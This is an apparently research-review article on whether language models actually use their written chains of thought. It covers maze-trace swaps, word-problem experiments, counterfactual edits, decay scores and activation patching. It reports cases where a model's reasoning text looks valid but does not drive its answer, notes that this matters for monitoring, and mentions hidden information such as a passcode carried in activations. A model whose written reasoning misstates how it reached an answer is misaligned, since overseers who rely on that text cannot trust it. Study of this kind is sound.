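All of these results come from a small model trained on one format. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested a general 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3, on addition. Dalton blocked the model's attention to the written carries instead of editing them, so that later steps could not read them. Blocking lines that apply a carry changed the model's later predictions more after preference training or reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples alone. This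 suggests that a less specialised model also uses its written carries, but blocking a line doesn't imply a particular answer that the model should then give, and a large change in the predictions doesn't necessarily make the answer worse.

Some evidence suggests that models haven't fully computed such values before writing them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated an earlier study that used probes, small classifiers trained to read a value from a model's internal activations. In the repeat, the probe recovered an intermediate result 64% of the time and the final answer 32% of the time before the chain of thought began. In the earlier study, probes applied during the chain reached 95% to 100%.

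### Search traces and how to check them

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, using only maze problems. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls. The model takes the maze as input and outputs a search trace, then a plan. The plan is correct if it leads from the start to the goal without crossing a wall.

The traces come from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

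f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* explores the cell on the open list with the lowest score, g + h, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. If two open cells both have g = 5, but one has h = 4 and the other has h = 8, their scores are 9 and 13, so A* explores the cell with the score of 9 first. The trace has a "create" line for every cell that joins the open list and a "close" line for every cell that A* explores.

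A checking program replays the model's trace line by line and rejects it if a line is malformed, if a cell is a wall or not next to the one just explored, or if the model closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal, or one whose path differs from the model's final plan. The list of errors doesn't include closing a cell that didn't have the lowest score, so a valid trace is a legal search but may not be the one A* would have made.

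Valmeekam and colleagues used two kinds of training maze. The model trained on mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of its correct plans came with a valid trace. The model trained on grids with randomly placed walls solved 56.2%, and only 81.1% of its correct plans had a valid trace. (A second training run of this model lists 64.9% and 58.9%, but the latter looks like a share of all answers. If so, about 91% of the correct plans had valid traces.)

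Correct answers had invalid traces more often on harder mazes. Another model was trained on loop-free mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. It solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and just over half of those solutions had valid traces.

An invalid trace can still be useful to the model, because a single malformed line, the most common fault, is enough to fail the check. A more interesting fault for a causal test is a mismatch between trace and plan, where the model carries out a legal search to the goal and then writes a different path. This happened in 8.2% of outputs from the model trained on loop-free mazes, while 42.6% had no fault. The plan therefore differed from the trace after about one in six of the legal searches that reached the goal. Some of these mismatches may be slips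 in copying a long path, but the model evidently did not always take its answer from the trace.

### Learning from other mazes' traces

Valmeekam and colleagues made the swapped training set by keeping every maze with its correct plan but shuffling the traces among the mazes. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on four kinds of test maze.

| Trained on | Without loops | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
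|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, plans only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

None of the traces from the models trained on swapped data passed the check. These models were still about as accurate as the others, and far more accurate on random walls and caves. Swapping only some of the traces gave worse results than swapping none or all, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

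Further training by reinforcement learning rewarded the models for correct plans. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% in the model that had learned from correct traces on random walls, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model also became more accurate, but the validity of its traces hardly changed.

The content of the traces did matter for a model that already had general training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on loop-free mazes, with the A* traces written out in English. The model did better with correct traces than with swapped ones on all five kinds of test maze, and worse with swapped traces than with none on four of them. On the mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with none. These results agree with those from the small models only in that the model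 trained on swapped traces did much better than one with no maze training, though the paper describes them as largely consistent.

### One result about a model, one about training

Zhu and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that one particular trained model's products depend on the numbers it has written. Valmeekam and colleagues show that a model can be trained to solve mazes well without correct traces, but they don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores its traces when it runs.

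Suppose a model learns from thousands of restaurant bills whose subtotals all come from other tables' bills. These subtotals don't help predict the totals, so the model has to learn to add the prices. If someone later changes the subtotal on a bill from 19 to 29, the model should still give the correct total of 24. A model that learned from bills with correct subtotals may well have learned to use them and answer 34. Both models can be equally accurate on ordinary bills.

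The small model trained without traces solved only 10% of loop-free mazes, and it is less clear why swapped traces help. Writing a trace gives the model more computation before it answers, and learning to predict one may teach it how cells connect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A further test could combine the two designs to measure the natural indirect effect. While a model trained on correct traces is running, it would be given the trace of another maze. The target answer would be the other maze's path, even if that path ran through walls in the original maze. A model that relied on the maze description would instead give the correct path for the original maze.

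*State over Tokens* (2025) helps interpret both results by distinguishing reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is the meaning a person gets from reading them. In the multiplication experiment, the two coincide because a written carry of 4 works as a 4 in the next step. In the models trained on swapped traces, the tokens may carry useful state, but that state cannot be the search they appear to describe.

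*Position* (2025), from the same group as the maze study, argues more broadly that people should stop treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. The maze results are good evidence that a trace can look like reasoning without being reasoning, but weaker evidence about models in general. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret.

### A follow-up with word problems

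Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap on iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems. The two papers share two authors, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. In one problem, salt marshes contain manatees, manatees contain organs, and the model must count the organs in a marsh. The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 is kept), so answers range from 0 to 22.

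The models have 124 million parameters and learned from problems with up to 15 operations.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

The 81.7% for swapped traces comes mainly from short problems. That model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven, compared with about 15% for a program that always answers zero. A swapped trace seems to be enough only when the model can find the answer without writing down the relevant values, which fits the multiplication results.

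Maze answers may depend less on the trace than iGSM answers do, because a maze answer is itself a sequence of steps, while an iGSM answer is a single number. The model writes the path one cell at a time, with the earlier cells in its context, so the path can partly serve as a trace.

The model trained on correct traces also gave correct answers after invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers followed invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors in format or arithmetic and failed because a step used the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, two quantities equal 21, and a step that uses the wrong one fails the check even though its result is right.

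The shuffled traces show more clearly that a trace can be useful without being valid. A model trained on lightly scrambled traces never produced a valid trace, yet it was as accurate as the model trained on clean ones. A scrambled sentence can still contain the number needed for the next step. Puduppully and colleagues didn't edit any numbers at run time, so their experiment can't confirm that the model was using those numbers.

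*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) uses a finer version of this design. Some of its training examples pair a wrong trace with the right answer, and others pair a right trace with a wrong answer, so the harm from wrong steps can be separated from the harm from wrong answers. An error can start in the first or last equation, and the share of examples with an error ranges from 10% to 100%.

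### Changing the question instead of the steps

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) changes the question and uses the old steps to predict the new answer, whereas the usual test changes a step and keeps the question.

The method starts with a model's solution to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A program replaces each number in the solution with a variable tied to its source, either the question or an earlier step, so that the solution can run on new numbers. The experimenter then changes one number in the question, runs the original solution with the new number, and asks the model the changed question. If the two answers agree, that is evidence that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

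In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model did each calculation correctly but followed the wrong plan. It multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get 82.

| Question | Old solution predicts | Model answers | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price raised to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
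| Eggs raised to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

The model didn't follow its stated procedure on either changed question, so both tests are evidence against the trace. Checking only the equations would have missed this problem. It would also miss the errors in about two thirds of the model's wrong solutions, because those contained no false equation.

In a separate check on 1,500 training problems, Hegde compared the old solution's prediction with the true answer to the changed question. The prediction was correct for 77.9% of solutions that had been right on the original question and 7.2% of those that had been wrong. A correct answer therefore usually came with a procedure that also works for other numbers, though this check doesn't measure how often the model followed that procedure. On the test questions, the prediction matched the model's own new answer for 54.5% of correct solutions and 16.4%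 of wrong ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from the model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which is old and weak. It answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly, so good solutions often failed the test because the model made a mistake the second time. Agreement is more informative, since 60.6% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 31.6% of all 847 solutions that Hegde could test.

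The test can also support a wrong solution if the model makes the same mistake twice. This happened with 95 of the 579 wrong solutions and could be more common in a model with more systematic errors.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the model's answer depends on its written steps. If a price in the restaurant bill question changes, a model that reads its written subtotal and one that adds up the prices again give the same new total. Hegde's method tests whether the written procedure describes how the model's answers change with the question, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer.

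## Logical proofs and bracket strings: how a step's influence depends on its place

Hegde's program had to work out from each solution which step used which number. For some logic puzzles, the generator records these dependencies when it creates the problem. Two examples are PrOntoQA, a set of short proofs about invented categories, and Dyck-n, a family of bracket puzzles. With this record, an experimenter can predict which steps an edit should change, as well as how it should affect the answer. Researchers have also used both tasks to study whether late steps matter less than early ones.

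### Proofs about invented categories

Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. A program builds a hierarchy of 3 to 10 categories, puts a named individual into one of them and climbs the hierarchy one rule at a time until the proof is long enough. Templates turn the hierarchy into the premises in the question and the proof into sentences. The templates are so simple that a program can translate a model's written proof back into logic and compare it with the question's one correct proof, called the gold proof.

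The categories normally have invented names such as "wumpus", so that a model can't rely on facts it learned in training about cats or mammals. With real categories, text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, did much better, apparently because it could skip steps whose conclusions it had already learned.

Here is a three-step problem in the same style:

1. Max is a yumpus.
2. Every yumpus is a tumpus.
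3. Every tumpus is a wumpus.
4. Every wumpus is a zumpus.
5. Every zumpus is a rompus.

True or false: Max is a zumpus.

| Step | Conclusion | Premises it needs | Earlier step it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max is a tumpus | 1 and 2 | none |
| 2 | Max is a wumpus | 3 | step 1 |
| 3 | Max is a zumpus | 4 | step 2 |

The answer is "true", and no step needs premise 5.

PrOntoQA's written proofs repeat each rule before using it, so an experimenter can edit the rules as well as the conclusions. An edit's implications depend on its place in the proof. If the last rule becomes "no wumpus is a zumpus", the proof implies that Max is not a zumpus, and the target answer is "false". If the first rule becomes "no yumpus is a tumpus", the proof implies only that Max is not a tumpus. He could still be a zumpus for another reason, so the edit breaks the proof without implying either answer. Even editing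 the last rule is a weak test, because there are only two possible answers and the original premises are still in the question.

### Brackets and depth

A Dyck-n string contains n types of bracket, and every bracket closes in the right order. With one type, a solver only needs to count how many brackets are still open. With several types, it must also remember their order, as *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) explains. Solvers usually do this with a stack, a list that adds each new opening bracket to the end and removes the last one when that bracket closes. After "[ {", the stack is "[ {", so the next closing bracket must be "}". The version in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, uses three types of bracket, and the model must supply all the missing closing ones.

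If a model writes out its stack of open brackets, each edit to the stack determines which closing brackets should follow. For example, changing the stack from "[ {" to "[ (" changes the correct next closing bracket from "}" to ")".

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the main study of both tasks, uses a weaker format. Each line gives the latest bracket and the number still open, such as "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", and the edit changes the 2 to a 1. A depth of 1 doesn't show which type of bracket is open, and the other lines still list the brackets in order, so a model could use the whole trace and still give the original answer.

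### A score for lost confidence

The study started with 100 correct chains of reasoning for each of three tasks: Dyck-n, PrOntoQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The researchers made up to five corrupted versions of each chain. They put an error in a different step of each version and deleted all the steps after it.

They kept a version only if its length was within two tokens of the original and the model did not assign it a much lower probability. This makes the errors less conspicuous, but it may also remove the ones the model was most likely to reject, which would raise the scores. They also kept only samples that the model answered correctly before the edit.

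The score is called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

LD = (highest logit of a correct answer token − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

LD is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring other token, and S is the average spread of the model's logits on clean chains. If the lead starts at 4, NLDD is 75 when it falls to 1, 125 when it falls to −1 (another token is now ahead), and −50 when it rises to 6.

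S has no effect on NLDD, because it is the same for the clean and the corrupted chain and cancels out of the formula. The paper presents S as the correction that makes different models comparable, but any comparability comes from dividing by the model's own clean lead.

The score uses only the first token of an answer, and many GSM8K answers are longer than one token. If a model splits numbers into digits, a change of answer from 18 to 16 may barely affect the score, because both start with 1.

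The "reasoning horizon", k*, is the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. According to the paper, k* comes 70–85% of the way through a chain, and the steps after it have little effect on the answer or do harm.

The table shows results for three small open models. Each cell gives the average NLDD, followed by the horizon.

| Task | Llama-3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma-2 9B |
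|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n (12 steps) | 3.0, step 11 | 9.5, step 11 | 12.5, step 9 |
| PrOntoQA (16 steps) | 20.6, step 16 | 84.3, step 16 | −52.5, step 11 |
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 96.7, step 6 | 96.1, step 5 | 61.5, step 6 |

(The paper's text swaps the PrOntoQA scores of Llama and DeepSeek, but its two tables agree with each other.)

Only three of the nine horizons fall within 70–85% of the chain, and a fourth is at 69%. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so influence does not decay after it. Results on GSM8K are closer to the paper's description, although its text puts the GSM8K horizon at step 5 of 6 rather than step 5 of 8. GSM8K solutions also vary in length, so only the longest contribute to the averages for the last steps.

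The Dyck-n scores are small and uncertain. A second table gives 0.6 for Llama, with a margin of error that includes zero. Gemma's accuracy on Dyck-n was 0%, which should have left no correctly answered samples to score. It is therefore unclear what its score of 12.5 measures.

### Gemma's negative score

On PrOntoQA, Gemma became more confident of the right answer when the chain contained an error. The paper calls this "anti-faithful" and suggests that the model had already worked out the answer and the chain was distracting it. But a model that ignored its chain would score about 0, and Gemma scored −52.5, so the text had a large effect, in an unexpected direction. Beyond the horizon at step 11, the score fell from −22.9 to −120.2, so late edits changed Gemma's confidence more than the edit at the horizon did.

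The questions may explain part of this. In the paper's example, the premises lead from "Sam is a zumpus" to "Sam is a gorpus", and the question is whether Sam is a wumpus. The answer is "false" only because no rule leads to that category. An error that breaks the chain doesn't make "true" more likely, and a corrupted rule that begins with "no" might make "false" more likely. Separate scores for true and false questions would test this. The questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other two models lost confidence on the same task.

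### What cutting the later steps does

NLDD compares a complete chain with one that is both corrupted and shorter. Suppose a model's lead is 1 after the first step of a correct chain, 2 after the second and 4 after the third, and an error in any step lowers the lead by 0.5.

| Edited step | Lead after the cut alone | Lead after the cut and the error | NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 87.5 |
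| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

The score drops steeply, although each error does the same damage. Most of the score for early errors comes from the missing steps. An experimenter could correct for this by cutting an unedited chain at the same place and measuring only the further loss from the error. The researchers made paraphrased steps as controls, and a chain cut after one of these would also work, but NLDD does not subtract these controls.

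A comparison with Jia and Mu suggests that, in arithmetic, it matters a great deal whether the model can continue reasoning after the cut. They tested the same Llama and Gemma models on GSM8K and also deleted everything after the edited step, but they let the model write new steps before answering. The edits led to wrong answers in only 3.9% of cases for Gemma and 12.4% for Llama. NLDD measures the model's confidence without letting it write the missing steps, and the scores were 61.5 for Gemma and 96.7 for Llama. The edits and measures also differ, but a model that can usually finish the problem correctly may still be unsure of the answer when it has to give it at once.

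Leaving the later steps in place would avoid cutting the reasoning short, but it can understate a step's influence. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), editing one step while leaving the rest intact rarely changed the outcome, probably because the model could recover using the other steps.

Deleting the later steps can't explain why the score peaks at the last step of PrOntoQA for two models, because no steps follow it. A simpler explanation is that the last step states the conclusion. In the paper's example, it reads "Sam is a gorpus, not a wumpus", and the model only has to turn this into "false".

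Garcia (2026) found a similar effect in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. On a set of made-up problems whose solutions did not end with the answer, the early steps mattered most. Late steps therefore appeared important largely because they contained the answer.

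The effect was much weaker in larger models. When the reasoning was right but the answer line was wrong, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends that every such study measure how well the model does with the question alone, report where the answer appears in the text, and corrupt all parts of the chain.

### Unused steps and answers already fixed

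If a late edit has little effect even after correcting for the cut, the model may not use late steps, or it may have settled on the answer before reaching them. The NLDD researchers acknowledge this limitation. Checking how sure the model already was before the edited step distinguishes the two explanations.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use a version of the early-answering test that makes the model answer after every sentence. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence after which the model's confidence rises most. They include only chains that helped, leaving out problems the model could already solve without one.

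On average, the boundary came nearer the middle of the chain than the end. Its position depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Confidence also rose suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* similarly found that the model can reach the same answer from a chain cut just before it commits.

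Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and cut the rest of the chain, the original answer survived in 61% of runs. When they made the same change after the boundary and kept everything before it, the answer survived in 95%. In the second case, the model could still read all the correct numbers before the boundary. This fits the explanation that earlier steps had already fixed the answer.

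However, Scalena and colleagues overstate their finding when they say that the later steps have little or no influence. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs. Wrong numbers in those steps could still change the answer, even though the model no longer needed the steps to reach it.

Garcia's results are a reason not to generalise from gpt-oss-20b. In his tests, models settled on fewer than 5% of their final answers early in the writing. He used mostly older models that write short solutions, whereas gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model that often keeps checking an answer after finding it. The models in the NLDD study are more like his, so it is uncertain whether they had settled on their answers before the late steps.

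A step's influence can also fall the later it comes in the chain, because an early error can spread through more of the steps that follow. Jia and Mu found that edits a quarter of the way through a chain led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% halfway and 22.5% three quarters of the way through. But the number of remaining steps explains part of this decline. Among edits with three or four steps remaining, the figures were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady decline. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than position. For Gemma, changing numbers caused wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a set of harder arithmetic problems.

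### Renaming a category in the premises

A gold proof also makes it possible to test whether each written step depends on the right premises. Nakamura (2026) did this with GPT-4o on 50 PrOntoQA problems in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, an ICLR workshop paper. He replaced one category with a new word, ran the model again and checked which conclusions had changed.

For premise 3 of the proof about Max, "every tumpus is a wumpus", Nakamura's main method replaces "wumpus" with "zqwumpus" in all the premises. Step 2 should then conclude that Max is a zqwumpus, while steps 1 and 3 should stay the same, because only step 2 uses premise 3 directly in the gold proof.

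The method found 150 of the 183 direct dependencies that he could score, and wrongly reported 39 others. Its precision was therefore 0.794 (150/189) and its recall 0.820 (150/183), which combine to an F1 score of 0.806. Some outputs could not be translated into logic. Counting all the unscored cases as "no dependency found" lowers F1 to 0.703.

Nakamura emphasises the comparison with a method that runs the model five times without changing the question. This method assumes that a step depends on every premise if it stays the same across runs, and its F1 was 0.343. A program that only looks for changes in a step's wording provides a more demanding comparison. It scored 0.787, almost as high as the full method. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose proofs were more regular, the program scored 0.874 and the full method 0.872.

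Nakamura also reports that 66% of the correctly solved problems had a step that did not respond to a premise it needed, and he describes this as a sign of "right answer, wrong reasoning". The 66% is not evidence of bad reasoning, because all 33 missed dependencies involve premises like "Max is a yumpus", which the method can't test properly. If "yumpus" becomes "zqyumpus" in premises 1 and 2, it still follows that Max is a tumpus, so step 1 correctly stays the same. Nakamura acknowledges this blind spot.

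Renaming the category in only one premise avoids the problem. If premise 1 becomes "Max is a zqyumpus" but premise 2 is still about yumpuses, step 1 no longer follows. The later steps no longer follow either, so the method wrongly marks them as directly dependent on premise 1. A filter that discounts a change when the step before it also changed removes many of these errors. With both kinds of renaming and the filter, F1 was 0.819.

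These figures come from a corrected version of *Interventional Grounding Audits*. The original workshop abstract reported an F1 of 0.783 and an unresponsive step in 28% of problems. Nakamura later found that some of the new words had received the "zq" prefix more than once, which broke the proof, and that his program had matched steps by number instead of content.

The audit changes the question (X) and observes the steps (M), so it tests whether X affects M, but not whether the answer (Y) depends on M. When "wumpus" becomes "zqwumpus", Max is still a zumpus and the answer is still "true". A model could update every step correctly and still take its answer straight from the premises.

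### Misses and false alarms

Testing only the final answer gives one result per edit, whereas a gold dependency graph predicts how each edit should affect every step. A miss is a step that should change but doesn't, and a false alarm is a step that changes when it shouldn't. Both need to be counted because a model that rewrote every step after any edit would have no misses. In Nakamura's audit, 36 of the 39 false alarms came from random variation between runs, even at a sampling temperature of zero.

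The same method could test edits to written steps, but PrOntoQA's linear proofs are a poor choice for this. Each step depends on the one before it, so a change to step 1 should affect every later step. No later step should stay the same, so the test can't check for false alarms. That check needs a proof with branches. For example, if a model must show that Max is a zumpus and that Ada is a rompus, an edit to the part about Max should not change the part about Ada.

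Most reasoning text comes without a gold graph. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, infer one from the text by identifying, for each step, a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to justify it. They then measure how much the model's prediction of a step A depends on the rest of the chain:

I(A; other earlier steps | question, supporting steps)

This is zero if the other steps add no information about what the model will write. In the proof about Max, step 3 needs only step 2 and premise 4. If the wording of step 1 still affected the model's prediction of step 3, Liu and colleagues would count that as unfaithful dependence. On mathematical and multi-step question-answering tasks, greater unfaithful dependence at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about it, but had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right.

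An inferred graph can be wrong, which lowers the model's score. For example, when a chain repeats a subtotal, the graph links the next step to only one copy, so a model that reads the other copy may appear unfaithful.

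## Invented lookup facts: editing the text compared with editing the activations

Free text often repeats its results, and PrOntoQA offers only two possible answers. The lookup problems of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoid both difficulties, because the model writes each intermediate result on its own numbered line and the answer is one name out of many. They used these problems to compare editing the text of a step, as most of the experiments so far have done, with changing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes from the text, while leaving the text unchanged. Changing the activations changed fewer answers, and they conclude that editing the text makes a model seem to depend on its written steps more than it does.

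### A two-step chain

Each problem lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", where r is a relation and X and Y are invented names. Here is a small example in the same style:

1. The guide of Brolka is Mundit.
2. The rival of Mundit is Fasko.
3. The rival of Tirvel is Quandel.
4. The guide of Oshpen is Dreevo.

Who is the rival of the guide of Brolka?

The model should write "Step 1: Mundit", "Step 2: Fasko" and "Answer: Fasko". Fact 4 is only there as a distraction.

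To test step 1, the experimenter writes an altered prompt in which the guide of Brolka is Tirvel. The answer to that prompt is Quandel, which becomes the target. The original problem doesn't need fact 3, but both prompts must include it so that the chain can continue from Tirvel. To test step 2, the experimenter changes fact 2 so that the rival of Mundit is Dreevo. The target is then Dreevo, and no extra fact is needed because the chain ends there.

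The benchmark has 50 problems for each length from two to six steps. With one altered version per step, that makes 1,000 altered versions.

To edit the text, the experimenter keeps the original prompt, changes "Step 1: Mundit" to "Step 1: Tirvel", deletes everything after that step and lets the model continue. A model that uses the written step will answer Quandel, and one that goes back to fact 1 will answer Fasko.

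### How activation patching works

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two models in the study, has 36 layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, using the numbers already there and, through a mechanism called attention, the numbers at earlier positions. When the model writes step 2, it can use "Mundit" only through the activations at that word's position, which are available to it at every layer.

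Activation patching replaces some of these numbers in one run with numbers from another:

h(position p, layer L, original run) ← h(position q, layer L, altered run)

The layers above L then continue from the new activations. If the answer changes, something in those activations affected it. Researchers often copy activations from an intact run into a corrupted one and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane instead copy from the altered run into the original one and look for a particular wrong answer.

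In the example, their procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt, where it writes "Step 1: Tirvel", and find the tokens that make up "Tirvel".
2. Store the activations at those tokens after layer L.
3. Run the original prompt with the model's original text up to the end of "Step 1: Mundit", and put the stored activations in place of those for "Mundit" at layer L.
4. Let the model continue, always choosing its most likely next token.

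They call the step causally load-bearing only if the final answer is Quandel.

The name in the text remains "Mundit". Below layer L, later positions can still use the original activations for that name, but above it they get the activations for "Tirvel".

### The controls

| Control | Where the activations go | Result for Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | The same activations, at an unrelated place in the text | 11.3% switch to the target (layer 8) |
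| Prompt fact | The new name's activations, at the changed fact in the prompt | 83% switch to the target |
| After the answer | The step's activations, once the model has answered | 0% |
| Donor name | A name from another problem, at the step | 1% to 15% switch to that name |

The 11.3% rate at random positions is high for a name that a model would rarely guess. The activations carry the new name wherever they are placed, so the model can probably sometimes retrieve it at later positions.

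The prompt-fact control changes the fact in the prompt that the step comes from. The model writes its whole chain again after the patch, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the resulting rate as the highest that a patch could achieve.

The donor name doesn't appear in the current prompt, so the model can't look up anything about it. Answering with that name would suggest that the model just repeats any inserted name. But at the last step, a model that uses the step should repeat the name, so a low rate of repetition there wouldn't be reassuring. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane evidently tested last steps in the main experiment, since they made 873 text edits in 224 runs, almost four per run.

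### What the two methods found

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to target after a patch | 76.9% (layer 8) | 54.8% (best middle layer) |
| Switch to target after a text edit | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| After a patch, two-step chains | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| After a patch, six-step chains | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

For Qwen3-4B, patches at layer 4 reached 78.3%, slightly better than at layer 8. The effect disappeared by layer 20. In the smaller model, which has 28 layers, it disappeared between layers 12 and 16. Both models seem to use the name from the lower and middle layers when processing later text, so replacing it in higher layers comes too late.

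Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then compared the methods item by item. The answer switched to the target only after the text edit in 111 cases, and only after the patch in 14. The published percentages imply about 640 cases where both methods worked and 86 where neither did. The text edit's success rate was therefore higher by (111 − 14) / 851, or 11.4 percentage points. This gap is far too large to be chance, but a significance test can't show which method is wrong.

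They also calculate that written steps carry about 96% of the achievable effect, but dividing 76.9 by 83 gives 93%. More importantly, text edits reached 88.2%, so 83% can't be an upper limit on how often changing the model's information leads to the target.

### Do text edits overstate faithfulness?

A text edit directly tests whether the model's answer depends on its written steps, which is what someone monitoring a chain of thought wants to know. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat patching as the standard and object that after a text edit the model may simply be rereading its transcript. But a model that rereads its transcript to get the answer is using its written steps. A patch at layer 8 tests only whether the answer depends on the activations at one layer and one position.

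The prompt-fact control suggests that patching sometimes fails to detect a model's dependence on a fact. The names are invented, so a model can learn who guides Brolka only from the prompt. Yet patching that fact failed to produce the target in 17% of cases. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes on the altered chain, and the model's accuracy on the altered prompts would show how many. In the rest, the model must have used the fact, but the patch didn't reveal it.

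A patch can fail in several ways. The model may have already read the original name in a layer below the patched one. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the procedure truncates the longer one, so the model may receive only part of the new name. The information may also have already moved elsewhere in the text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) warn of this last problem in *Bypassing the Rationale*, noting that a patch can have no effect even though the chain influenced the computation earlier.

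Other experiments suggest that the relevant information is spread out. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) measured how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's predictions, then patched the places that seemed to matter most. This recovered only 16.2% of the suggestion's influence in one model and 19.3% in another. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein split the activations of two old, small models into separate features and moved some of them from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. In the larger model, useful information was spread well beyond the features that differed most.

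The size of the gap also depends on the layer patched. A patch at the bottom of the model is almost the same as swapping the word, which is partly why Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made layer 8 their main result. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models judged worked solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Patching in a wrong answer at all layers changed the verdict about as often as replacing the answer in the text. A patch at layer 20, by contrast, has no effect, but the resulting 88-point gap doesn't measure how much text edits overstate faithfulness.

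A patch can also transfer information that isn't in the text. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained a probe on a model's stored states at the tokens of a short written summary. The probe recovered the digits of a hidden passcode with 60–70% accuracy, although the summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode. Activations for "Tirvel" from the altered run may likewise contain more than the name, perhaps even a trace of Quandel, so a switch to the target wouldn't prove that the written name alone caused it.

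### Where the gap comes from

The gap for Qwen3-4B was 20.2 points on two-step chains and 6.6 on six-step chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness most on easy problems, where fluent reasoning inspires the most trust.

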